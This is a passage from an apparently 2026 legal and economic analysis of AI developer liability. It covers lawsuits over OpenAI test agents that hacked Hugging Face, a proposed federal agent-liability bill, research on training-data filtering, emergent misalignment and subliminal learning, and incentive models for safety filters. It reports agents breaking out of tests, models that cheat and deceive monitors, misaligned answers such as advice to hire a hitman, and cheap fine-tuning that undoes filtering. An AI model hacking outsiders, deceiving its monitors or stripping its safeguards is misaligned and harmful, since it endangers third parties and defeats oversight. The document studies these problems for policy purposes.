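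In these tests, the developer had trained the model, set the task and run the software, so it had no user to blame. Its best defence is that no human meant to break into anything, because the main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally requires intent. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) treats it as an open question whether a company faces liability under the act when an autonomous agent does the hacking.

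On 29 September the non-profit group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law over a break-in at Hugging Face. The group relies on another state statute, in force since January 2026, that forbids a company that developed or used an AI to argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. The 2026 statute removes one defense, but the computer crime law still requires that OpenAI acted knowingly. The 2026 statute's wording also refers to harm to the plaintiff, so the group may have to explain what it lost in a break-in at another company.

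California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, brought a broader case in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. He accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance, which means endangering the public, and of misleading people about its testing. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). Besides the weak containment, Bonta objects that OpenAI developed and trained models that cheat, deceive their monitors and attack outsiders. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out over a problem every major lab has found, and that the company has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. The non-profit's case is in the same court, which had not ruled on either lawsuit by early December.

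Bonta is seeking fines of $2,500 per violation. If each of 80 incidents counted once, the total would be $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The total could be far larger if the court counted every person OpenAI allegedly misled. He is also asking the court to order OpenAI to change how it tests its models and to give up any profits from the practices he calls unlawful. Those orders would probably matter more than the fines.

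A foreseeable danger is easier to prove than an intention to hack, which favours Bonta's nuisance claim. He must still show that losing control of test agents endangers the public and not only the companies whose systems they enter. OpenAI's point about its competitors is a weak defence, since a whole industry can be careless, but it may help the company show that nobody yet knows how to prevent such incidents reliably.

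### The senators' proposal

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want to settle the question of intent by changing the federal statute. Hawley announced the plan on 29 September and chaired a hearing on rogue agents the next day. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported on 1 October that the two senators had introduced the bill.

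*美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes the proposed AI Agent Accountability Act. An operator would be criminally and civilly liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. A developer would be too if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to install reasonable safeguards. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could take either to court, including for attempts and conspiracies. Senator Murphy said that executives might go to prison.

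After the summer's incidents, no leading developer could credibly claim not to know that its agents could hack. Most cases against developers would therefore depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable. A developer could choose where to put them, for example in training, in the test environment or in monitoring software. Under the bill, a prosecutor would have to prove much less than a record company does under *Cox*, which requires proof that the defendant wanted the infringement.

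"Should have known" is a negligence standard, which is a low threshold for sending somebody to prison. Hawley described the target as reckless design, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk. An engineer who honestly but wrongly believed that a test environment was sealed might have been negligent without being reckless. Civil liability for negligence is ordinary, so the senators could keep it and reserve prison for recklessness.

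Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the hearing that hacking laws can be hard to apply because legislators wrote their intent requirements for human criminals. He urged Congress to make developers strictly liable, so a victim such as Hugging Face would not have to prove that the developer acted unreasonably. He also thought existing state tort law and federal consumer protection law were flexible enough to hold AI companies accountable, which makes the need for a new statute less obvious.

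Most of the other Republicans at the hearing worried about falling behind China. Roll Call quotes Joni Ernst of Iowa as saying that "we must continue to innovate". Competition with China is a reason to weigh the burden of safeguards, but it doesn't explain why Hugging Face should bear the loss when another company's test goes wrong. Democrats on the panel wanted mandatory safety standards and reviews. President Trump preferred the safety commitments that AI executives had signed at the White House the day before the hearing, which he called "morally binding", though nobody can sue over a breach of them.

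The bill would be harder to apply to open-weight models. A court would have to decide whether safeguards that anyone can remove from a downloaded copy were reasonable. If they were not, releasing the weights of any model good at hacking could become a crime. According to 葉, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban open-weight models, arguing that such models strengthen defences and transparency.

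Other members of Congress would intervene earlier. In September, Senate negotiators were discussing a bill that would let the commerce secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable precautions, according to Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). 凤凰网's *美参议院酝酿AI监管立法* (2026), summarising the same Reuters report, says that government reviewers could also test the products themselves, and that Trump suggested existing powers were sufficient. In the House, Lieu's bill would make companies report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security and preserve the evidence, including the model's weights. The preserved evidence would help whoever has to prove what an agent did and why. All these proposals lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them.

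## Deep Ignorance and emergent misalignment: experiments on what training data causes

Preserved weights let an expert test how a model behaves, but they don't record which training data made it behave that way. A rule about training choices makes sense only if changing the data reduces the harm. Otherwise, the rule would cost money without protecting anyone. And before a court can make a developer compensate a particular person for a training choice, someone has to trace that person's harm to the data.

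### Removing dangerous biology from the training data

The most direct way to learn what some data does is to train one model with it and another without it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this to study biology knowledge that might help someone make a biological weapon. The researchers, mostly from the non-profit EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, used as a stand-in scientific knowledge that is related to such weapons but fairly harmless by itself.

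The Deep Ignorance filter had two stages. First, software searched every document for suspicious terms from a list, such as "pathogen". About 92% of documents contained too few of these terms to need a closer look. A small language model, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, then checked the rest and removed those it classified as dangerous. This second stage took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the main model. The strictest version skipped it and removed every document the word list caught, which was 8.42% of the main collection. This is simpler but also removes more harmless biology documents.

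The team trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, which is small by current standards. The filtered models did no better than guessing on the dangerous subjects when they had to judge each possible answer separately. The researchers saw no loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading compared with the unfiltered model.

The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on 305 million tokens of text about the removed subjects. The models resisted relearning it for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards that developers add after pretraining. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly broke one of those safeguards, but it had no such effect on the filtered models.

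This is close to what a claimant needs in a product liability case that requires proof of a reasonable alternative design. The filtered model is a safer version that somebody has built, at a known cost and with little measured loss of usefulness.

The filtered models could still use information in the prompt. The researchers had another AI write 1,000 questions from summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the right summary. A filtered model with a search tool could therefore still help with a subject it never learned, though it may help less than a model that knows the subject. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that human experts search the web better than novices and that the same may be true of models, but lists the size of this difference as an open question.

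Filtering also seems to work better on knowledge than on behaviour. When other teams removed toxic text from their training data, some of the resulting models were easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, whereas a model can pick up rudeness, or a willingness to help with anything, from almost any text. If so, their results would support a legal claim about virology papers in the training data much better than they would have supported Garcia's claim that toxic conversations in the training data helped cause her son's death.

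### What filtering is worth once the weights are public

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without an output filter, and can often use a few hundred steps of fine-tuning to undo its training to refuse dangerous requests. Data filtering needs no software running alongside the model, so it keeps some effect after release. The size of that effect depends on how hard it is to teach the model the missing material.

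Several teams made filtering stronger in 2026. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. A model trained on unfiltered data could have predicted medical text as well as their largest model, which had 1.8 billion weights, using one seven-thousandth of the computing power. To match a model trained with whole documents removed, it would have needed about one thirtieth. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical text and also adjusted the weights during pretraining to make the model worse at predicting it. Restoring the knowledge in a model with a billion weights then took more than 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone.

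Other results suggest that filtering can be undone cheaply. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, studied models trained on protein sequences instead of sentences. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse at tasks involving viruses and hardly affected their other abilities. But fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the measured performance on virus tasks for about $80 of rented computing power, even in the largest model. The team also estimated that undoing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 if the attacker already had suitable text.

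O'Brien and colleagues note that the dataset they used for their attacks came from a project that cost more than $200,000, including tests. Filtering therefore protects best against people who cannot assemble the removed material or don't know how to train a model. It offers little protection when the material is in a public database, as protein sequences generally are.

In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) question whether missing knowledge explains the resistance at all. A model multiplies some of its weights together, so making one set of these weights eight times larger and the other eight times smaller doesn't change any of its answers. It does change how fast the model learns. After this adjustment and 293 rounds of fine-tuning, the filtered model from *Deep Ignorance* scored 69.3% on the questions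 in its fine-tuning data, against 68.9% for the unfiltered model. Without the adjustment, the filtered model scored 58.5%.

The adjusted model still scored lower than the unfiltered one on new questions, 54% against 60%, but with only three runs of each, this difference may be chance. The experiment weakens the claim that filtering is hard to undo. The finding that the filtered model knew less when its developers released it still stands, and it matters if most people who download a model never fine-tune it on dangerous biology.

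### Insecure code and advice to hire a hitman

In the filtering experiments, the harm and the data were about the same subject. Fine-tuning can also cause harm that seems unrelated to its data. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks. In each, a user asked for help, and the answer was code with a security flaw and no comment or warning.

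As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also told a user who was fed up with their husband to consider hiring a hitman, and said that AI should enslave humans. The researchers call this emergent misalignment, where misalignment means behaviour the developer didn't intend. On questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. The rate was about 50% for a fine-tuned version of the newer GPT-4.1.

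The comparison models are the most useful part of the experiment for a court. A model fine-tuned on secure code did not behave this way. Neither did one fine-tuned on the same insecure code in examples where the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a security class. The researchers therefore think the behavior came from the apparent intention behind the answers, which was to give bad code to a trusting user. An inspector who looked only at the code could not have told the harmful dataset from the harmless one.

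Negligence depends partly on what a developer could foresee, and Betley and colleagues write that their first results, released in February 2025, surprised even researchers in the field. A company that made this mistake in 2024 would have a good excuse, but a large developer that made it today would have a much weaker one.

Other researchers have since found the same effect after training models on bad medical advice, dangerous tips for extreme sports and risky financial advice. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice raised the model's rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%.

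### Villains in the pretraining data

One explanation is that the model already had a harmful way of answering and fine-tuning brought it out. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI compared the internal activity of models before and after such fine-tuning. They found a pattern, which they call a "toxic persona", whose strength predicted whether a model would become misaligned. Fine-tuning an affected model on a few hundred harmless examples restored its normal behaviour. According to Betley and colleagues, the same research found that at least 75% of the coding examples had to be insecure to cause the effect, so a few bad examples in a large dataset would probably not be enough.

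In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the origin of such patterns in a million web documents of the kind used in pretraining, and kept finding stories about villains and domination. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could use a model's internal state before fine-tuning to predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards.

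If this explanation is right, the harm has at least two causes, and different companies may be responsible for them. Suppose a bank fine-tunes another company's model on poor financial advice, and the model then tells a customer to do something dangerous. The bank chose the advice, but the original developer chose the stories about villains. Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, applies to AI the problem of many hands, an older idea that responsibility is hard to locate when many people contribute to an outcome. In this example, though, a court could reasonably focus on the bank, because checking a few thousand examples of financial advice is ordinary care and it would be absurd to expect the developer to remove every villain from the training data.

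Researchers still disagree about why the effect spreads so far. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites work suggesting that training reaches general bad behaviour more easily than bad behaviour confined to one subject. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), the question remains open, and the measured rate of misalignment can change substantially when a different AI judge scores the same answers or the threshold for calling an answer misaligned changes.

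*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found the effect more fragile than earlier work implied. In its experiments, a few good examples seemed to correct a misaligned model almost at once, but this depended largely on the length of the answers in the data. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could make the model misaligned again. An expert witness who relied on a single dataset and a single judge to score the model's answers would therefore be easy to challenge.

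### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

Developers often train a new model on text that an older one wrote. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) told a version of GPT-4.1 to love owls and then had it continue lists of numbers. They removed anything that was not a properly formatted list and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the remaining lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards, although the training data contained only numbers.

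The researchers call this subliminal learning, and they found that it can also pass on misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the insecure code, had it generate lists of numbers, and removed every list containing any of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A copy of the original GPT-4.1 trained on the remaining lists gave misaligned answers almost 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for copies trained on numbers from aligned models. Training on the misaligned model's correct solutions to school maths problems led to misaligned answers about 8% of the time, even after another AI had screened the solutions for signs of misalignment.

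The effect generally appeared only when both models had started from the same weights, or very similar ones. A proof by Cloud and colleagues helps explain this. If two models start out identical and one changes slightly, training the other for one small step to imitate any of the first model's outputs will almost always move it in a similar direction. Training on the numbers can therefore also pass on a preference for owls. The same step has no such effect on a model whose weights are arranged differently. Hidden references to owls would be a poor explanation, because a different model should have been able to pick those up too.

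It is uncertain how often this happens in practice. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, tested open-weight models and found that the effect depended on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computation by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. When they fine-tuned all the weights, the effect disappeared. It also usually disappeared if the model's standing instructions differed between training and testing. They could not check whether LoRA explains the results with GPT-4.1, because OpenAI does not publish the details of its fine-tuning service.

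In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) found that one model's hidden trait can also pass to another through scores. The second model trained only on its own answers, which the first model scored. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) cites research in which traits spread through the choice of training examples, but also cites findings that subliminal learning is brittle.

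A rule that only required developers to inspect their data would not catch subliminal learning. A claimant who obtained the dataset in a lawsuit would find only numbers, which a filter for harmful content would not have removed. A record of which model produced the data would be far more useful. A developer usually knows which model that was, and can test it for bad behaviour before training another model on its output.

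### Estimating which documents influenced an answer

Suppose a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a drug, and the patient wants to know which document the error came from. If the chatbot used retrieval, the page may be in its logs. If it recited a long passage word for word, a reader can usually identify the source from the passage, as with the song lyrics in *GEMA v. OpenAI*. Most answers involve neither retrieval nor recitation, and the developer would have to infer the source from the model's weights.

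The most reliable test is to retrain the model without the suspect document and see whether the answer changes. This would be far too expensive for a leading model, and a single run might not be conclusive because training is partly random.

Training-data attribution estimates the result without retraining. The best-known methods use influence functions. Software calculates which way each training document pushed the weights and which way the weights would have to move to make the answer more likely, then compares the two. For example, a model might have only two weights. A document pushed the first up by 2 and the second down by 1, and raising either weight makes the dangerous answer more likely by the same amount. Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives (2 × 1) + (−1 × 1) = 1, so the document made the answer slightly more likely. Real models have billions of weights,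 and the calculation also has to correct for how they interact, which is possible only approximately for large models.

One variation, *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026), trains one copy of the model towards a given answer and another away from it, then ranks training documents by how differently the two copies predict them. Another, *Concept Influence* (2026), traces a behaviour, which may span many answers, to training data. This could suit a lawsuit about flattery, where the complaint concerns hundreds of messages.

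These methods can list suspect documents, which may be a good start for an investigation, but the scores are much weaker as proof. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which the estimates only weakly matched what happened when researchers removed the documents or changed their weight in training. *Under the Influence* (2026) objects that earlier tests on pretraining data never checked whether high-scoring documents had the relevant property. A page about the dose of a different drug might score highly because it has the same layout as the chatbot's answer.

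According to *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), attribution also becomes less accurate when several documents contain the same information or when unrelated ones resemble the answer. A complete search takes a lot of computation because it means processing the whole training collection again. Vetter and colleagues searched a million documents, which would be at most about 1% of a modern collection of at least hundreds of millions. Outsiders usually cannot search at all, since they have neither the data nor the weights.

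### What a court could reasonably ask for

If 40 websites gave the same wrong dose and together caused a model's error, removing any one of them would probably not have prevented it. A court that required the patient to name the responsible document would therefore reject the claim, even if there were strong evidence that the data as a whole caused the error.

Courts have dealt with a similar difficulty in cases about toxic chemicals. A doctor usually cannot show which molecule caused a worker's cancer, so experts compare people exposed to the chemical with people who were not. The equivalent for a model is to compare versions trained with and without a class of data, such as insecure code or virology papers.

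The comparison can be strong evidence. In the insecure code experiment, the rate of misaligned answers rose from zero to 20%, so practically every misaligned answer from the fine-tuned model was due to the fine-tuning. These rates apply to questions the researchers selected, so in a lawsuit the experts should run the claimant's own conversation through both versions of the model many times and have more than one evaluator score the answers.

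Developers can often afford such a test for fine-tuning, because they may still have the earlier version of the model. OpenAI, for example, had the models from before and after the April 2025 update that made its model flattering. Comparing them would show what the whole update did. To find out how much of the change was due to users' thumbs-up ratings, OpenAI would have to repeat the fine-tuning without them, which costs much less than pretraining a new model.

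To show the effect of pretraining data, experts would normally have to compare models smaller than the developer's. The filtering experiments weaken the objection that these smaller models differ from the developer's own, at least in disputes about a model's knowledge. Rathi and Radford found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with model size, and Maiwald and colleagues generally found the same. A small model may therefore understate the effect filtering would have had on the developer's model. The experiments did not measure behaviour such as flattery, so this argument would not help in a case about such behaviour.

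A newer training method might provide the comparison without a second model. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, gave a model separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Text on each subject always updated that subject's module and only sometimes updated the rest of the model. In tests on models with up to 5 billion weights, switching a module off gave results close to those of a model that had never been trained on the text. A developer that trained this way could answer a court's question by running the same prompt with the module on and off. But the developer would have to choose the modules before pretraining, so the method wouldn't help with a kind of harm that nobody had anticipated.

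## What each rule leads developers to invest in

Before anyone is hurt, a developer must decide whether filtering its training data is worth the money. The decision depends partly on how much of any later harm it expects to pay for. Economists worked out how this expectation affects spending on safety long before language models existed, using examples such as drivers, polluting factories and explosives.

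### Harm weighed against the cost of care

In *Liability for Accidents* (2008), Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School explains how much a company should spend on care. Let x be what the company spends, p(x) the chance of an accident at that level of spending, and h the harm an accident does. The expected harm is p(x)h, so a 1% chance of $10,000 in harm is an expected harm of $100. Society bears x + p(x)h in total, so the company should spend more on care as long as each extra dollar prevents more than a dollar of expected harm.

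Under strict liability, the company pays for both its precautions and the harm, so the choice that costs it least also costs society least. Under negligence, a company that has taken reasonable care pays only for its precautions. If courts set the standard of care where the total cost is lowest, the company will meet it, because otherwise it would have to pay for the harm too. But a court then has to know what the company did and what better precautions would have cost and achieved.

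Either rule gives a company too little reason to take care if it doesn't expect to pay for all the harm. Victims may never find out who harmed them, or may decide not to sue. The company may have too little money to pay them. Or somebody else may control the precaution that would have prevented the harm.

### An example with two filters

In a hypothetical case, a developer's model will cause expected harm of $100 million. Data filtering costs $20 million and prevents 60% of the harm. An output filter costs $10 million and halves whatever harm is left.

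| Precautions | Their cost | Harm left | Total cost | Developer's cost if it pays for 60% of the harm | Developer's cost if it pays for 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Data filtering | 20 | 40 | 60 | 44 | 36 |
| Output filter | 10 | 50 | 60 | 40 | 30 |
| Both | 30 | 20 | 50 | 42 | 38 |

A developer that has to pay for every harm will choose both filters. Liability for outputs is then enough, and nobody has to inspect the training data.

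If the developer has to pay for only 60% of the harm, it buys the output filter alone. Adding data filtering would cost 20 and reduce harm by another 30, but it would save the developer only 18 in payments.

A developer that must filter its training data but is not liable for outputs has no reason to buy an output filter, so it invests only in data filtering. The total cost is again 60.

Together, the two rules lead the developer to use both filters, because once it has filtered its data, an output filter costs 10 and saves it 12 in payments. But if only 40% of the harm leads to payment, the output filter saves 8, so the developer leaves it out. Adding the training duty then only makes the developer filter its data instead of its outputs, which reduces the harm to victims from 50 to 40 but adds 10 to the cost of precautions.

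With these numbers, liability for outputs is enough by itself if developers pay for more than two thirds of the harm. If they pay for between half and two thirds, adding a training duty leads them to add the missing filter. If they pay for less than half, the law would have to ensure that more victims are compensated or require the output filter as well.

Courts could also raise the damages. Shavell shows that if a company has only a probability q of having to pay, multiplying the damages by 1/q restores its incentive to take care. If q is 60%, a victim who wins would receive about 1.67 times the harm, and the developer would buy both filters even without a training duty. However, the court would have to estimate how many victims never come forward, which is hard when some of them don't know that a model was involved.

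Negligence can work better than strict liability when many victims go unpaid. Suppose courts consider it reasonable care to use both a data filter and an output filter. A developer with both spends 30 and owes no damages. With only an output filter, it spends 10 and leaves 50 of harm, so it owes another 30 if 60% of that harm leads to payment. It therefore buys both, because adding the data filter removes all of its liability rather than part of it, as under strict liability. Each victim of a developer without a data filter would still have to show that one would have prevented the harm. It would have prevented 30 of the remaining 50, or 60%, which would satisfy some courts but not others.

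The weakness of negligence is that it doesn't limit how much of a risky activity a company carries out. A developer with both filters owes nothing for the remaining 20 of harm. If a product would earn 40, the developer will launch it under negligence, where it pays only the 30 for precautions, but not under strict liability with full payment, where it also pays for the harm and the total is 50. Shavell gives research and development as an example of something difficult to include in a standard of care. A court might therefore examine a developer's filters without asking whether the developer should have trained such a capable model.

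### Why a training duty can miss

A regulator may not know how much harm data filtering prevents. Suppose it prevents only 10%, which could happen if the harm comes from a model's manner rather than from particular facts. An output filter alone would still give a total cost of 60. Requiring data filtering as well would raise the total to 75, because the developer would spend another 20 to prevent 5 of harm.

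Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) finds that neither liability nor regulation reduces risk properly by itself. Regulators know too little about the risks, while companies may escape lawsuits or be unable to pay. Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) also considers administrative cost. Lawsuits cost a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives, according to estimates he cited in 2008. But they arise only after harm, whereas a regulator also has to check developers whose models never hurt anyone.

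AI developers usually know far more than regulators about their own data, which favours liability. But much of the harm may be hard to trace to developers, which favours a duty. Shavell's reasoning therefore supports some combination of liability and a duty, provided that the duty requires a precaution that works.

The combination fails if meeting the duty excuses the developer from liability. In the two-filter example, the developer would then filter its data but skip the output filter, because it would owe nothing for outputs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as opposing such an excuse. Amodei wants regulation in addition to existing liability, with companies responsible for harm when they fail to take reasonable care.

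### When the developer does not control the output

Now suppose a separate deployer pays for every harmful output and the developer pays for none. The deployer installs an output filter, which cuts its cost from 100 to 60. The developer doesn't filter its data, because it would spend 20 and save nothing.

The companies could still make a deal. With the output filter in place, data filtering would reduce the deployer's payments from 50 to 20, so the deployer should be willing to pay up to 30 more for a model trained on filtered data. But the deployer would need to verify that the developer had filtered the data, and deployers often cannot do so that far up the supply chain. Such a deal matters less if victims can also sue the developer, as the EU's Product Liability Directive allows for defective components.

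If the weights are open and users leave out the output filter, only data filtering helps. A developer will pay for data filtering if it bears more than a third of the harm. If only users are liable, the developer has no financial reason to filter, and many users could not pay for serious harm. A training duty is therefore more useful here than anywhere else in the example. The 60% figure is optimistic for users who want the missing material, since they can sometimes restore it cheaply.

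A disclaimer costs almost nothing but can weaken the developer's incentive to buy filters. If it defeated every claim, the developer would buy neither filter and the full 100 of harm would remain. If it defeated half the claims against a developer that otherwise pays for 60% of the harm, the developer would pay for only 30%. It would still buy the output filter, but even a training duty would no longer lead it to buy both filters.

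Warnings can also improve safety. Shavell points out that customers who fully understand a product's risks will pay less for a risky one, which rewards the manufacturer for making it safer. This does not help someone like Walters, who was not using ChatGPT.

### A weak rule for deployers can reduce safety

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) analyses a case in which one company develops a general-purpose model and another adapts and sells it. The paper studies minimum safety standards, not liability, but a standard that applies only to the adapting company resembles a rule that makes only deployers liable for outputs.

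In their simplest economic model, safety is a single number that the developer raises from zero and the deployer can then raise further. In their main example, each company pays the square of the amount it adds, so large improvements are disproportionately expensive. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies share the revenue, which equals the final level of safety. If they split it equally and there is no regulation, each adds 0.25, for a final level of 0.5.

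Now a regulator requires the deployer's finished product to reach 0.49. The developer can stop investing in safety, because the deployer must make up the difference to sell anything. The product ends up at 0.49, slightly less safe than without the rule. The developer's profit rises from about 0.19 to 0.245, and the deployer's falls from about 0.19 to almost nothing.

Laufer and colleagues proved that, in this one-number version, at least one weak standard always backfires this way if the two companies share the revenue. The loss of safety is larger when the developer keeps more of the revenue. A standard at or above the level the companies would have reached on their own cannot backfire.

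Standards for both companies can work much better. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the finished product must reach 1, safety doubles and each company's profit rises to 0.25. An informal promise would not have achieved this, because once the developer had invested, the deployer would earn more by doing less than it had agreed to do. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why companies sometimes call for regulation.

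In the model, a deployer can replace whatever safety work the developer leaves out. This is only partly true of AI, because a deployer can add an output filter but can't remove virology papers from the developer's pretraining data. The model also includes customers who can reward safety, but not strangers who are injured. It gives good reason to distrust weak rules aimed only at deployers, but it doesn't predict the effects of liability.

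Laufer and colleagues cite two related models. In one, by Xu and others, openness backfires when deployers compete. In the other, an older model by Viscusi and Moore, a single firm facing product liability chooses how much to invest in safety and innovation.

### Companies that cannot pay

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analysed what happens when people or firms cause more harm than they can pay for. Suppose the expected harm of 100 is a 1% chance of a disaster costing 10,000, and the developer is worth 3,000. The developer can lose at most 3,000, so its expected payment is only 30, as if 70% of the harm led to no payment. It will therefore buy only the output filter.

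*Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers* (Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, 2005) challenges the usual view that companies' inability to pay and victims' failure to sue weaken care in the same way. The example shows one reason the effects differ. A precaution that halves the size of the disaster, from 10,000 to 5,000, saves this developer nothing, because it would lose its 3,000 either way. If the developer could pay in full but only 30% of victims sued, the same precaution would halve its payments.

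Higher damages don't deter a company that has no money left to pay them. Shavell (2005) examined requirements that people hold enough assets or liability insurance before they take part in a risky activity. Without such requirements, people with few assets take part too often and with too little care.

The largest developers can pay for most ordinary claims. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports that Anthropic's share prospectus listed about $131 billion on hand. The $1.5 billion *Bartz* settlement was just over 1% of that amount, though the company had also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power. But Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes the company's warning in the prospectus that a catastrophe would be more than any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", could cover.

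Insurance can strengthen or weaken a developer's incentive to take care, depending on what the insurer can check. If the insurer can check both the data filter and the output filter, it can charge a premium equal to the harm that remains, and the developer will buy both filters to lower its premium. An insurer can test an output filter fairly easily, but it may not be able to tell how the developer filtered its data two years earlier. If the premium is the same with or without data filtering, the developer saves nothing by paying for it.

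Shavell explains that insurers who cannot observe how careful a customer is typically sell only partial cover, so that the customer still has something to lose. An insurer might also exclude AI from a policy completely. An exclusion preserves a rich developer's reason to take care, but it may leave a small deployer's victims unpaid unless the law requires companies to have insurance before they offer the product.

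### What developers have paid for

Anthropic's purchases of printed books fit the theory. The company began buying them before any court had ruled on its pirated library, so it may have been anticipating liability, or it may simply have wanted better copies. Its later settlement, spread across all of the roughly seven million files it downloaded, comes to about $214 per file, which is more than most books cost.

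Alsup did not require a training licence for purchased books, so pressure to buy books is not necessarily pressure to buy licences. Anthropic's prospectus still defends fair use while warning investors about copyright liability, according to *Anthropic’s IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data* (2026), a post on the newsletter ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld. In Germany, lyrics stored in the weights can infringe even if a filter stops the model from ever outputting them, so a developer has more reason to buy a licence or remove the songs from its training data.

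Stability AI's response to Getty's lawsuit is the best evidence that liability for outputs leads developers to build output filters. Blocking Getty's prompts was cheap and ended a specific claim, while retraining the model would have cost much more and done little to help Stability in that lawsuit.

Adam Raine's parents allege that OpenAI blocked requests for copyrighted text but not conversations about self-harm. If so, the reason may be that publishers sued OpenAI before bereaved families did. But it may also be that software can recognise a copied article more easily than a dangerous conversation, so the contrast is weak evidence about the effect of lawsuits.

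Other changes have too many possible causes to attribute to liability. Character Technologies barred under-18s from open-ended chat while it faced lawsuits, press coverage and attention from Congress. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update within days, before any court could have ordered it to. It may have feared future claims, but the model's faults were also publicly visible.

### Anthropic's pause in November 2026

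On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models, its most capable ones, until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which are output filters that look for attempts to use a model for harm. He said the classifiers "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (Johnson 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

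Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the delay was mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. The company was therefore investing in both training and filters.

Both decisions were expensive. A company earns nothing from a model it has not released, and Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models.

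Amodei justified pausing the release by citing the company's own standard for its filters, not the risk of a lawsuit. Liability may still have mattered, since a company hacked with Claude's help could sue Anthropic for negligence, and Anthropic warned investors about such misuse in its prospectus. But it had a more immediate reason to worry about regulators, because the US government had forced it to withdraw two models in June.

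Publicity also put pressure on Anthropic. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers had recently broken with the company. More than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. A coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, had just declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Amodei described the training delay as proactive and said no security incident had prompted it.

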